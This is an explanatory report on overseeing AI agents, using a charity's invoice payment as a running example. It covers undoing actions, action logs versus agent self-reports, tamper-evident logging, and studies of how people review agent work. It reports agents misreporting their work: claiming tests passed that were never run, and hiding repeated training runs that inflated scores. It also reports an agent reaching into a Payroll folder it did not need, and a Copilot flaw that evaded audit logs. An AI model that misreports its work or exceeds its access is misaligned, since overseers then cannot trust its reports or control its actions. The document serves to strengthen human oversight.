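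Software often has to prepare for an undo before it makes the change. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools with three parts. The first saves what is needed to reverse the action, the second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before correcting Northgate's bank details, for example, the software would save the old account number. *CoAgent* treats outgoing emails and payments as impossible to reverse. Restoring Northgate's old number would not bring back money that the charity had already sent to the new one.

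Little research on agents addresses how to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to reverse changes. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent's own system, such as payments. Commercial products have begun to appear. ITdaily's *Rubrik launches Agent Rewind to correct errors made by AI Agents* describes one as letting organisations trace and undo an agent's mistakes.

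Software must be able to determine that an action is irreversible before the action runs if it is to warn a person in time. *POLAR* (2026) criticises existing recovery systems for agents because people can check how a reversal works only after the action has run. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services state whether an action can be undone and by what deadline, since a service might cancel an order but keep the payment. According to Kaseya's *August 11, 2026 SaaS Alerts release notes* (2026), its assistant for managing Microsoft accounts now does a simpler version of this, checking whether it can undo an action before proceeding and warning the user if it can't.

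For Northgate, the warning would have to treat the two staged changes separately: "You can restore the old bank details later, but you may not be able to recover the £2,400."

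## Action records: the log, the summary and the agent's own report

Once an agent's action has taken effect, the manager depends on records to find out about it. These include the action log, the agent's self-report and sometimes a plan written before the agent starts. The language model writes the plan and the self-report, and the software around it writes the log.

Products often mix different kinds of action record. A trace, the step-by-step display of an agent's work, may put log entries next to sentences written by the agent without labelling which is which. If a line reads "Checked the supplier register", a manager needs to know whether the software recorded a call to the register or the agent only wrote that it had looked.

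### How much of the work a self-report covers

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the three records in a collection of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. In sessions with both a log and a self-report, the report mentioned about one in eleven actions on average.

The researchers call the share of logged actions that a report leaves out its omission:

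omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Suppose the charity's agent made 22 tool calls while handling the Northgate invoice, and its final message mentions only two of them, the email to the supplier and the prepared payment. Omission is then 1 − 2/22, or 0.91, the same as the study's average.

That high figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The formula matches each claim to at most one action, so "I checked eleven earlier invoices" would count as covering only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if all four claims matched different actions, omission would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93.

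Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also estimated that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log from the report alone. Their reader was a language model, which listed the types of action that the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Length limits this score too, since a list of six actions, all of the right type, would score only 0.18 against a log of 59. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, but a person who knows the work would add them. For example, the charity's manager would assume that an agent that had prepared a payment had opened the invoice.

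An incomplete report was only a weak sign that something had gone wrong. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Which omissions matter

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. A good summary should leave out routine steps, so whether a high omission score is a fault depends on which actions are missing.

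In the Northgate case, the final message leaves out 20 calls. Eighteen are routine: the agent listed the invoice folder, opened the invoice, searched the register, opened eleven earlier invoices from Northgate and checked the inbox four times. The manager would want to know about the other two, which are the proposed correction to the register and an attempt to open the Payroll folder. The system refused that attempt because the contractor had by then narrowed the agent's access.

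If the agent added those two calls to its message, omission would fall only from 0.91 to 0.82. A score that counts only the four calls that matter is more useful, and it would fall from 0.5 to 0. Someone has to decide in advance which calls matter. Yan's four groups (spending, sending, deleting and private information) are a reasonable start, but they could miss the change to Northgate's bank details, so the charity would have to add a fifth group for changes to the register.

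The two scores can be far apart. In the coding sessions, only 0.3% of the actions matched the researchers' patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Reports that mentioned all of these actions and no others would still have left out 99.7% of what the agent did.

Neither score picks up a missing detail. Both count the email to Northgate as mentioned, although the message leaves out the address.

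An agent's report can also claim a result that no action in the log would have produced. About a third of the claims in the coding reports were about outcomes. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another it reported sending its changes to the team's shared copy of the code, but the log contains no such step. At the charity, the equivalent would be an agent reporting "confirmed with the supplier" when the log contains an email but no reply.

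The study cannot show how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, while the researchers accepted 36. The two agreed so poorly that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from the model's overall count of unsupported claims. The study also covers only coding agents, and an invoice agent's reports might omit much more or much less. The researchers considered two collections of other agents' work but used neither, one of them because it contained none of the text the agents wrote.

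### Reports that follow the plan, and reports that flatter

An agent's report can also resemble its plan more than what it actually did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions implied by each report with the order in the plan and in the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the closer its report tended to be to the plan relative to the log, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Reports were not typically closer to the plan than to the log, however.

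Some of that correlation comes from how the measure works. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot score as closer to the plan than to the log. Only sessions that departed from the plan could show drift. The comparison also uses just six broad types of action. The drift is plausible, but the study doesn't measure it well.

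If it does happen, it could mislead the charity's manager. Suppose the agent planned to email Northgate at the address in the register, the email bounced, and the agent then used the address on the invoice. A report that followed the plan would list only the register address and omit the riskier one. Departing from the plan is not a fault, though. The coding agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to correct the work when an agent had strayed further from its plan. The plan is therefore a poor checklist, but the manager can usefully ask about any planned step that is missing from the log.

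An agent's report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better method for training AI models. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did not come close to matching a recent method published by human researchers. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the results, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods seem more original than they were.

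This was one research task, and experts found the problem only by checking the work closely. But the same thing could easily happen in an office. An agent might email three addresses for Northgate, get a reply from one, and report that the supplier had confirmed the change. The report would be accurate, but it would omit the two unanswered emails, which are what the reader would most need to know about.

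### What a log entry must contain

A log can correct such a report only if its entries contain enough detail. Shi and DiFranzo recommend connecting each action to the request that started it, the permission and policy that applied, the data it touched, the time, and any check or referral to a person. For the charity's email to Northgate, a useful entry would look like this:

| What the entry records | The Northgate email |
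|---|---|
| Who asked | The finance manager, in the task "Process March invoices" |
| Who acted | The invoice agent, from its own email account |
| Permission that applied | May send email. No limit on recipients. |
| Action and details | Email to accounts@northgate-billing.example, asking whether the new bank account is correct |
| Result | The mail server accepted the email at 10:42 |
| Approval | None. The rules did not require one. |

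The first row is easy to lose when agents pass work to each other. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket they can't cancel. Their agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. To find out which of the three made the mistake, someone needs records from each that share an identifier, so they can follow the request from start to finish.

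A useful log also records where the agent found the address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. An explanation written by the model would be another self-report, but ordinary software could search the results of earlier calls for the address and find that it first appeared in the invoice.

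Several groups are working on common formats, mostly as internet drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months and that nobody has to follow. One is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft on agent identity. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, had adopted it by September 2026. The minimum fields in the July text (IETF, 2026) include who the agent acted for, which tool it used and whether the system authorised the request. They do not include whether the action succeeded or, as Zhao noticed, an email's recipient.

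*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that does record results, giving each entry one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. But to protect privacy, the format stores the details of a tool call only as a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text. Software can check whether an original email matches the code, but nobody can read the address from the code. The format lets organisations keep the details in a separate system linked to the log. The charity would need that second system, because a log that met only the minimum in both drafts could show that the agent successfully used the email tool without showing whom it wrote to.

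For high-risk uses, Sharif also requires two entries for any payment, one before it runs and one after. If the system crashes in between, there is only the first entry, and the manager knows to check with the bank before trying again.

### From log entries to sentences

Most managers can't read a log in its raw form, but software can turn it into sentences. Each type of call gets a fixed sentence with gaps, and the software fills the gaps from the log entry. PERMIS uses a similar method to produce English from access rules. For the Northgate invoice, the result might be:

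| What happened | Log entries |
|---|---|
| The agent emailed accounts@northgate-billing.example about a change of bank account. **This address is on the invoice but not in the supplier register.** | 16 |
| The agent prepared a payment of £2,400 to the account ending 9042. It is waiting for your release. | 21 |
| The agent proposed adding the account ending 9042 to Northgate's entry in the register. It is waiting for your release. | 22 |
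| The agent tried to open the Payroll folder. **The system refused.** | 15 |
| The agent checked the inbox four times. The fourth check found a reply from the address it had emailed. | 17–20 |
| The agent listed the invoice folder, opened Northgate's invoice, searched the register and opened 11 earlier invoices. | 1–14 |

The summary lists the actions with consequences first, as Shi and DiFranzo recommend for an agent's users. It groups the routine ones on one line, so the manager can see that they happened without reading fourteen entries. Clicking a number should open the original entry, including the full text of the email and the reply.

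Every log entry from 1 to 22 appears exactly once in the summary. Software can enforce this rule, which prevents a summary from omitting the Payroll attempt. A language model could write more natural sentences than a template, and software could check that each amount and address appears in the linked entry. Checking the verbs would be harder. "Northgate confirmed the change" and "A reply came from the address on the invoice" could link to the same entry, but the log supports only the second.

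Shi and DiFranzo similarly think a record should never use the word "verified" without stating who did the checking, what evidence they used and how independent they were of whoever acted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome for which the log contains no check. In the charity's display, the agent's final message could appear below the table, under the heading "The agent's own account". A note beside "confirmed the bank details" could read, "The log shows a reply from an address that is not in the register."

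Refused and failed actions belong in the table even though they changed nothing. The refused attempt on Payroll shows the manager that the agent tried to access something it did not need. A failure may explain a strange step that follows it, such as a second email to a different address after the first one bounced. Timeouts need careful wording. If the bank's system does not respond, "The payment failed" could lead the manager to pay twice. The correct wording is "The bank did not respond, and the payment may have gone through."

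The display depends entirely on the log. If the software never recorded an email, the table could account for every entry in the log and still leave the email out.

### What "the log is tamper-proof" can mean

Suppliers often offer protection against tampering as a reason to trust a log. The usual method is a hash chain:

1. When the software writes an entry, it calculates a hash of that entry. Changing a single digit in the entry would produce a different hash.
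2. The next entry includes that hash, along with its own contents.
3. To check the log, software recalculates every hash and compares it with the one stored in the following entry.

If someone changes the recipient in entry 16, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 17. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate the later hashes, and the rebuilt chain will pass the check. To catch this, another party has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash at a given time. The charity could send one to its outside accountant every Friday. If someone changed a March entry in April and rebuilt the chain, it would not match the accountant's copies. Entries written since the last checkpoint would remain unprotected.

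So the accurate term is "tamper-evident". In a list of common claims about agents, Zhao classes "tamper-proof" as one that no evidence can establish, because signatures, chains and checkpoints can only expose a change after it has happened.

A hash chain detects only changes made to a log after the software writes it. Dai and colleagues added one to a coding agent's log and then made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed the check all 28 times because nobody had altered the log afterward.

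*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents but explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, so it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. A buyer who hears "tamper-proof audit trail" may reasonably think the trail is also guaranteed to be complete.

### What "every action is logged" would require

Zhao requires a second record to support the claim that every external action is logged. The agent must not write this record, and every external action must reach it. Someone then checks each record against the other. If the mail provider lists an email that isn't in the log, the log is missing an entry. If the log contains an email that the provider doesn't list, the email may have failed to send or the log entry may be false.

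Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which handles all of the firm's outgoing email, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log does not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The records don't show which of these happened. If nobody else could use the agent's account, only the first two explanations would remain, and either would disprove the claim that every action is logged. Giving the agent its own mailbox is cheap, and the charity could do it this week.

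In another of Zhao's cases, the firm lost the log that should have contained an approval when it moved its data to new storage. Someone may still have given approval, so the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and leave the question of approval open.

Dai and colleagues tested how well a second record works. They recorded the agent's messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed, all from outside the agent's own software. They then made one alteration in each of 66 logs, such as deleting an entry or changing a test result. A mechanical comparison of the logs with the second record found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The comparison also led them to the coding agent whose records omitted tool calls. When the model sent several calls in one reply, that agent's software refused them and recorded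 neither the calls nor the refusal. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs.

In the test most useful to an office, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The outside record of the model's messages contained the same false result because that was what the model had received. Only the outside record of the test program showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The best second record therefore comes from where the action takes effect, which for the charity means the mail provider and the bank. A saved copy of the agent's conversation with the model is a weaker substitute.

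A system can also reduce gaps in its records by saving the record before the agent acts. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that several published designs let an action go ahead before it has been logged, or even when logging has failed, so an action may leave no evidence. A stricter design withholds permission until the record is safely stored. The drawback is that a fault in the log stops the agent, so a full disk could hold up forty payments. The stricter design is probably still the right choice for payments. However, it covers only actions that pass through the checkpoint where the system gives permission, and comparing records cannot rule out an action that avoided every recorded route.

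Reading files is the hardest activity to record. An email leaves a trace with the mail provider and a payment leaves one with the bank, but if an agent opens the March salaries file, the only trace may be in the log of the service that stores it. Even a major supplier's log can miss that a file was opened. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without creating an audit log entry, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*.

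Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of the gap, which could happen by chance or be caused deliberately by a user. Microsoft normally records this kind of access as a Copilot event rather than an ordinary file opening, so when the Copilot event was missing, the log had no record of the access. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it that August, but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. A records officer who relied on the log from before the fix could have wrongly certified, in good faith, that nobody had used Copilot to read a confidential file.

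Korman found the flaw by accident, when he was trying to create log entries to test one of Pistachio's own products and noticed that some never appeared. The charity's manager can run a similar test by asking the agent to open a harmless file, email a colleague and try something the rules forbid, then looking for all three in the log. The manager should word the requests in different ways and repeat them on different days, because Copilot's log worked normally for most ordinary requests and a single test could easily have missed the gap.

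## What people find when they review an agent's work

Even a complete, clearly written log protects the charity only if the manager notices the mistake in it. When several researchers gave people an agent's work that included errors, people missed a large share of them. So far, better displays have improved people's speed and confidence more than their accuracy.

### An agent that guessed the price of a ticket

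Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows a trace of its plan, its actions and the pages it visited. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it at any point.

One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times a year. Of the twelve completed attempts, ten ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

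The answer also depended on details the task didn't specify. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and Washington residents could get a different price by ticking a box. The agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers accepted default choices like this one unless a participant had asked for something else, so the results could have been even worse under a stricter standard.

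Some participants saw a warning sign and ignored it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. A different participant, in an easier food-ordering task, read the trace as a careful reviewer should, but it incorrectly showed that the agent had added three items to the basket, which held only two.

### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

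Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second, a citation display, justified the answer in a short paragraph with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions.

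In the second study, 12 people used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one. They could also reply that there was not enough information, and the researchers counted that reply as correct for some tasks.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

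The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so changing a few of them would have changed the order. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. The checklist was the slowest to use, partly because people found it disconnected from the narrative of what the agent did. They went back to the original trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

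### Faster checking, with the same number of errors missed

In the third study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full trace, so clicking a requirement took the reader to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the plain trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

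Overall accuracy was 73% with the plain trace and 77% with the new display. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages the paper reports.

| | Plain trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
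| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the new display than with the plain trace. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they used the plain trace. When people missed an error, they were more than a point more confident with the new display.

With so few participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. Many participants also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which a manager with forty payments to release is unlikely to do for each one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this repetition may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

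*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found much the same pattern in a separate experiment, which tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Such a tool could save a lot of reading, because in the 96 agent runs the researchers examined, only about a quarter of the steps were needed to check the answer. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with the tool and half with a standard display of the answer and its source links, and both versions included the step-by-step trace. Half the answers were wrong, in one case because the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit.

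Participants who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. They submitted correct answers 82% of the time with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted correct answers 68% of the time with the tool and 61% without it. Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool, up from 4.82 without it.

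People also checked answers differently with the tool. They completed half of the correctly answered tasks without leaving it, compared with 2 of 42 tasks with the standard display, where they kept going back to the web to compare the answer with what they could find themselves. This saves effort but makes the reader depend on the tool's choice of pages. In a technical test, the tool found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, so someone who never leaves it could miss an error on one of the others.

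### Why a sensible process is reassuring

When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Others were reassured by seeing evidence, even though it did not support the answer.

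A sensible plan is some evidence of a good result, so these readers had some reason to rely on it. But an agent can still make mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. Looking up the aquarium's prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the cost of a pass was the right method, but one of the prices was wrong. A summary of the method wouldn't show that error.

The Northgate case has the same structure. A flowchart would show the agent noticing the new bank account, emailing the supplier, receiving a reply and preparing the payment, which are the steps a careful finance assistant would take. It would probably leave out where the agent found the email address.

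Errors also tend to occur early, and later work then hides them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the end of that trace would think the colleague was slow to reply.

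In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate, because a language model annotated the records and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. But if they are roughly right, the evidence a reviewer needs is often in the record, dozens of ordinary steps away from the error. A note that the email address is not in the register would therefore help the charity's manager more than a shorter account of the whole process would.

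People also tend to check what is easy to check. Nine of the 12 participants in the third study checked things such as the arithmetic and missed errors elsewhere. Arithmetic is a poor place to look for an agent's mistakes, because an agent can correctly add up revenue from the wrong reporting period. *FinVerify* (2026) classified 190 wrong runs from financial reasoning tasks and found only two with an arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error.

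### How to build a requirements-and-assumptions display

The checklist is still the most promising of these designs. Participants praised the list of assumptions in particular, because it showed them choices they had not known the agent was making. An organisation could copy the version from the third study as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, write down the requirements, meaning everything that must be true for the result to be correct. If the task is to find the price of a train ticket for Friday, one requirement is that the search covers only Friday's trains.
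2. When the agent finishes, mark each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and add a short explanation. The study used a green tick, a yellow question mark and a red cross.
3. List the assumptions, which are decisions that affected the result but were hard to foresee. In a task about museum membership, one was that the family did not want to bring guests.
4. Link every requirement and assumption to its evidence. Clicking on one should highlight the relevant step and screenshot, and a further link should open the original web page.
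5. Put a count at the top of each list, so that the reader can see at once how many requirements remain unknown or contradicted.
6. Keep the task, the result and the full trace in the same window.

For the Northgate payment, the requirements might look like this:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is in the supplier register | Met | Register entry for Northgate Catering |
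| The amount matches the invoice | Met | Both are £2,400 |
| The account matches the register as it stood before the agent's changes | **Contradicted** | The register has 3318 and the payment has 9042 |
| Northgate catered the event | **Unknown** | The agent found no record either way |

Two assumptions would go below the table. One is that the email address on the invoice belongs to Northgate, and the other is that the charity has not already paid for the event under a different invoice number. The manager can check both without reading the log.

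The study's display based its ticks on the agent's trace, so when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. At the charity, ordinary software could instead set the first three statuses by comparing the payment with the register and the invoice. Where no independent check exists, the status should stay at "unknown", even if the agent reports no problems.

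Participants' suggestions included putting the most important assumptions first, highlighting unconfirmed requirements, and letting the user change an assumption and have the agent act on it. Two participants became suspicious when the list of assumptions was short or empty, which is sensible because an agent that has overlooked a choice will not list it. The researchers wrote every requirement and assumption by hand. In a real product, a language model would have to write most of them, and it might omit an important assumption. The manager should therefore write the requirements for any type of task that recurs monthly.

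### Finding information and finding mistakes

Some studies test only whether people can find information in a trace. With *AgentGUI*, the display that improved quiz scores, the eight participants also took 38% less time per question (90 seconds instead of 145) and reported less effort and frustration. But the researchers told participants where in the display to look and did not ask them to judge whether the agent had done the work properly, so a manager could answer every quiz question about the Northgate trace correctly and still release the payment.

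*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people found mistakes and recorded where attempts failed. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at these two tasks.

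The tasks included a billing program that was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's balance but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got towards a test of that kind:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
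| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who read and edited the code directly. People made some extra effort in nine tasks out of ten, so laziness does not explain these results. The most common failure was checking the work without looking for anything specific. In 23 tasks, people only reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five others, they had the evidence on the screen but misread it.

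Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, telling people which errors they missed looks more useful than urging them to be careful.

### Calibrated trust and the feeling of control

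A person's trust in an agent is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability. The charity manager's trust is well calibrated if the few payments the manager doubts turn out to be wrong more often than the rest. It is badly calibrated if the manager feels just as sure about the payments that are more likely to be wrong, even if most payments are fine.

The new display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study made people's confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. With the plain trace, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally confident either way. These results rest on only 11 missed errors for each display, but a manager who uses doubt to decide what to recheck would have lost that warning.

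In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed a hidden defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, and seeing their earlier mistakes did not significantly reduce it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. People who caught one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they caught. These ratings were useful only for comparing checks by the same person, since some people give higher ratings than others. A department head might learn more by asking "Did you check this batch as carefully as usual?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

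Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise an influential theory by Lee and See, which holds that to calibrate their trust in a system, people need accurate information about how well it performs, how it works and what it is for. The theory assumed that a designer had chosen what the operator would see. But an agent writes much of the account of its own work, and if that account omits most of what it did, the reader has little basis for judging how far to trust the agent.

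In Yan's approval study, the people who let the most overreach through felt about as much in control, meaning able to steer or stop the agent, as the other participants did. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, they did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and identified four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. The charity's manager can hold back the £2,400 but may not see the email address, and a more prominent stop button would not change that.

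### Seeing the problem in time

Someone who supervises an agent while it works has a chance to prevent errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants, who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person had to be involved.

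The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than whether they corrected the ones they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions by as much. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they could tell that their judgement was needed, and that having the controls was not enough. No strategy scored best on every measure of how people felt about it.

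Experienced software developers seem to have reached a similar view from practice. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they set limits beforehand and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the result. The charity could similarly decide, before the agent starts, that it may confirm new bank details only at the address in the register. Making that decision in January takes a minute, whereas finding the wrong address in March requires the manager to notice one line among many.

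### Whether people who know the work do better

Most of these participants were programmers or worked for technology companies. An accountant might well miss a fault in an agent's code but catch a payment to the wrong supplier that an engineer would approve. Some evidence supports this idea, but one study gives reason for caution.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Because the work in that study was Python programming, the result suggests that knowing the work matters more than knowing the tool. The study compared only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. But a charge followed by an equal refund exposed the billing defect, and a bookkeeper could have suggested that test without reading any code.

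Agents make mistakes that finance staff are equipped to catch. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets and found that on harder tasks the workbooks still looked complete and well organised, but the calculations were more often wrong. The best agent got the final figures right in 59% of the harder tasks. One agent recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, and another modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. The benchmark did not test reviewers, so it cannot show how many accountants would have noticed these errors.

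In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who used marketing data at work but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of a television company's sales, which a language model had produced by writing and running code. Participants saw a plain-language explanation in place of the code, and the researchers had corrected any explanations that did not match the code.

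The conditions were very favourable for reviewers. The record was readable and faithful, a highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers would earn a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and everybody missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, one analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most of the marketers did not object, although they would surely have thought of Christmas if a colleague had asked about the peaks.

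Virk and Liu conclude that the difficulty is in applying one's knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants also noticed wrong statements more often than missing ones, which is a problem when the agent's error is leaving out a step.

The way an AI's explanation was laid out made some difference to whether people noticed flaws in its work. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this in the original explanation. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, eight of the nine who read the explanation as numbered steps noticed it, but only four of the nine who also saw two alternatives for each step did. On other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help people find more flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Participants found many of the alternatives too technical to judge.

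An alternative written in the reader's terms might work better. A finance manager needs no knowledge of software to understand "The agent wrote to the address on the invoice. It could have used the address in the register." None of these studies tested such wording on a finance manager, but it avoids the difficulty the marketers had, because the question becomes one about a supplier instead of the agent's method. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is slightly encouraging. Half of its participants came from fields outside computing and engineering, such as business and law, and the tool showed participants ordinary web pages instead of an agent's steps. The paper does not report whether that half did as well as the engineers.

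These laboratory studies could understate or overstate how well staff would review an agent's work in an office. A finance manager has a job and a charity's money at stake, whereas one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem worth more effort. But participants in several of the studies faced a wrong answer about half the time, so suspicion was often justified, while the charity may see one bad payment in several months.

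Rare errors are probably harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent completed one task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden defect, people fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so this may be partly luck. A smaller study of four software engineers, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), also observed attention falling as a task went on, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. If one success is enough to make a programmer less careful, the charity's manager will be least watchful when the fortieth payment, the one to Northgate, follows thirty-nine correct ones.

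## Periodic audits, division of duties and legal requirements

A periodic audit covers months of permissions and actions at once, and may still help a manager who released a bad payment discover what went wrong. Organisations did such audits long before they had AI agents, so there is some evidence about how well people do them.

### Access reviews

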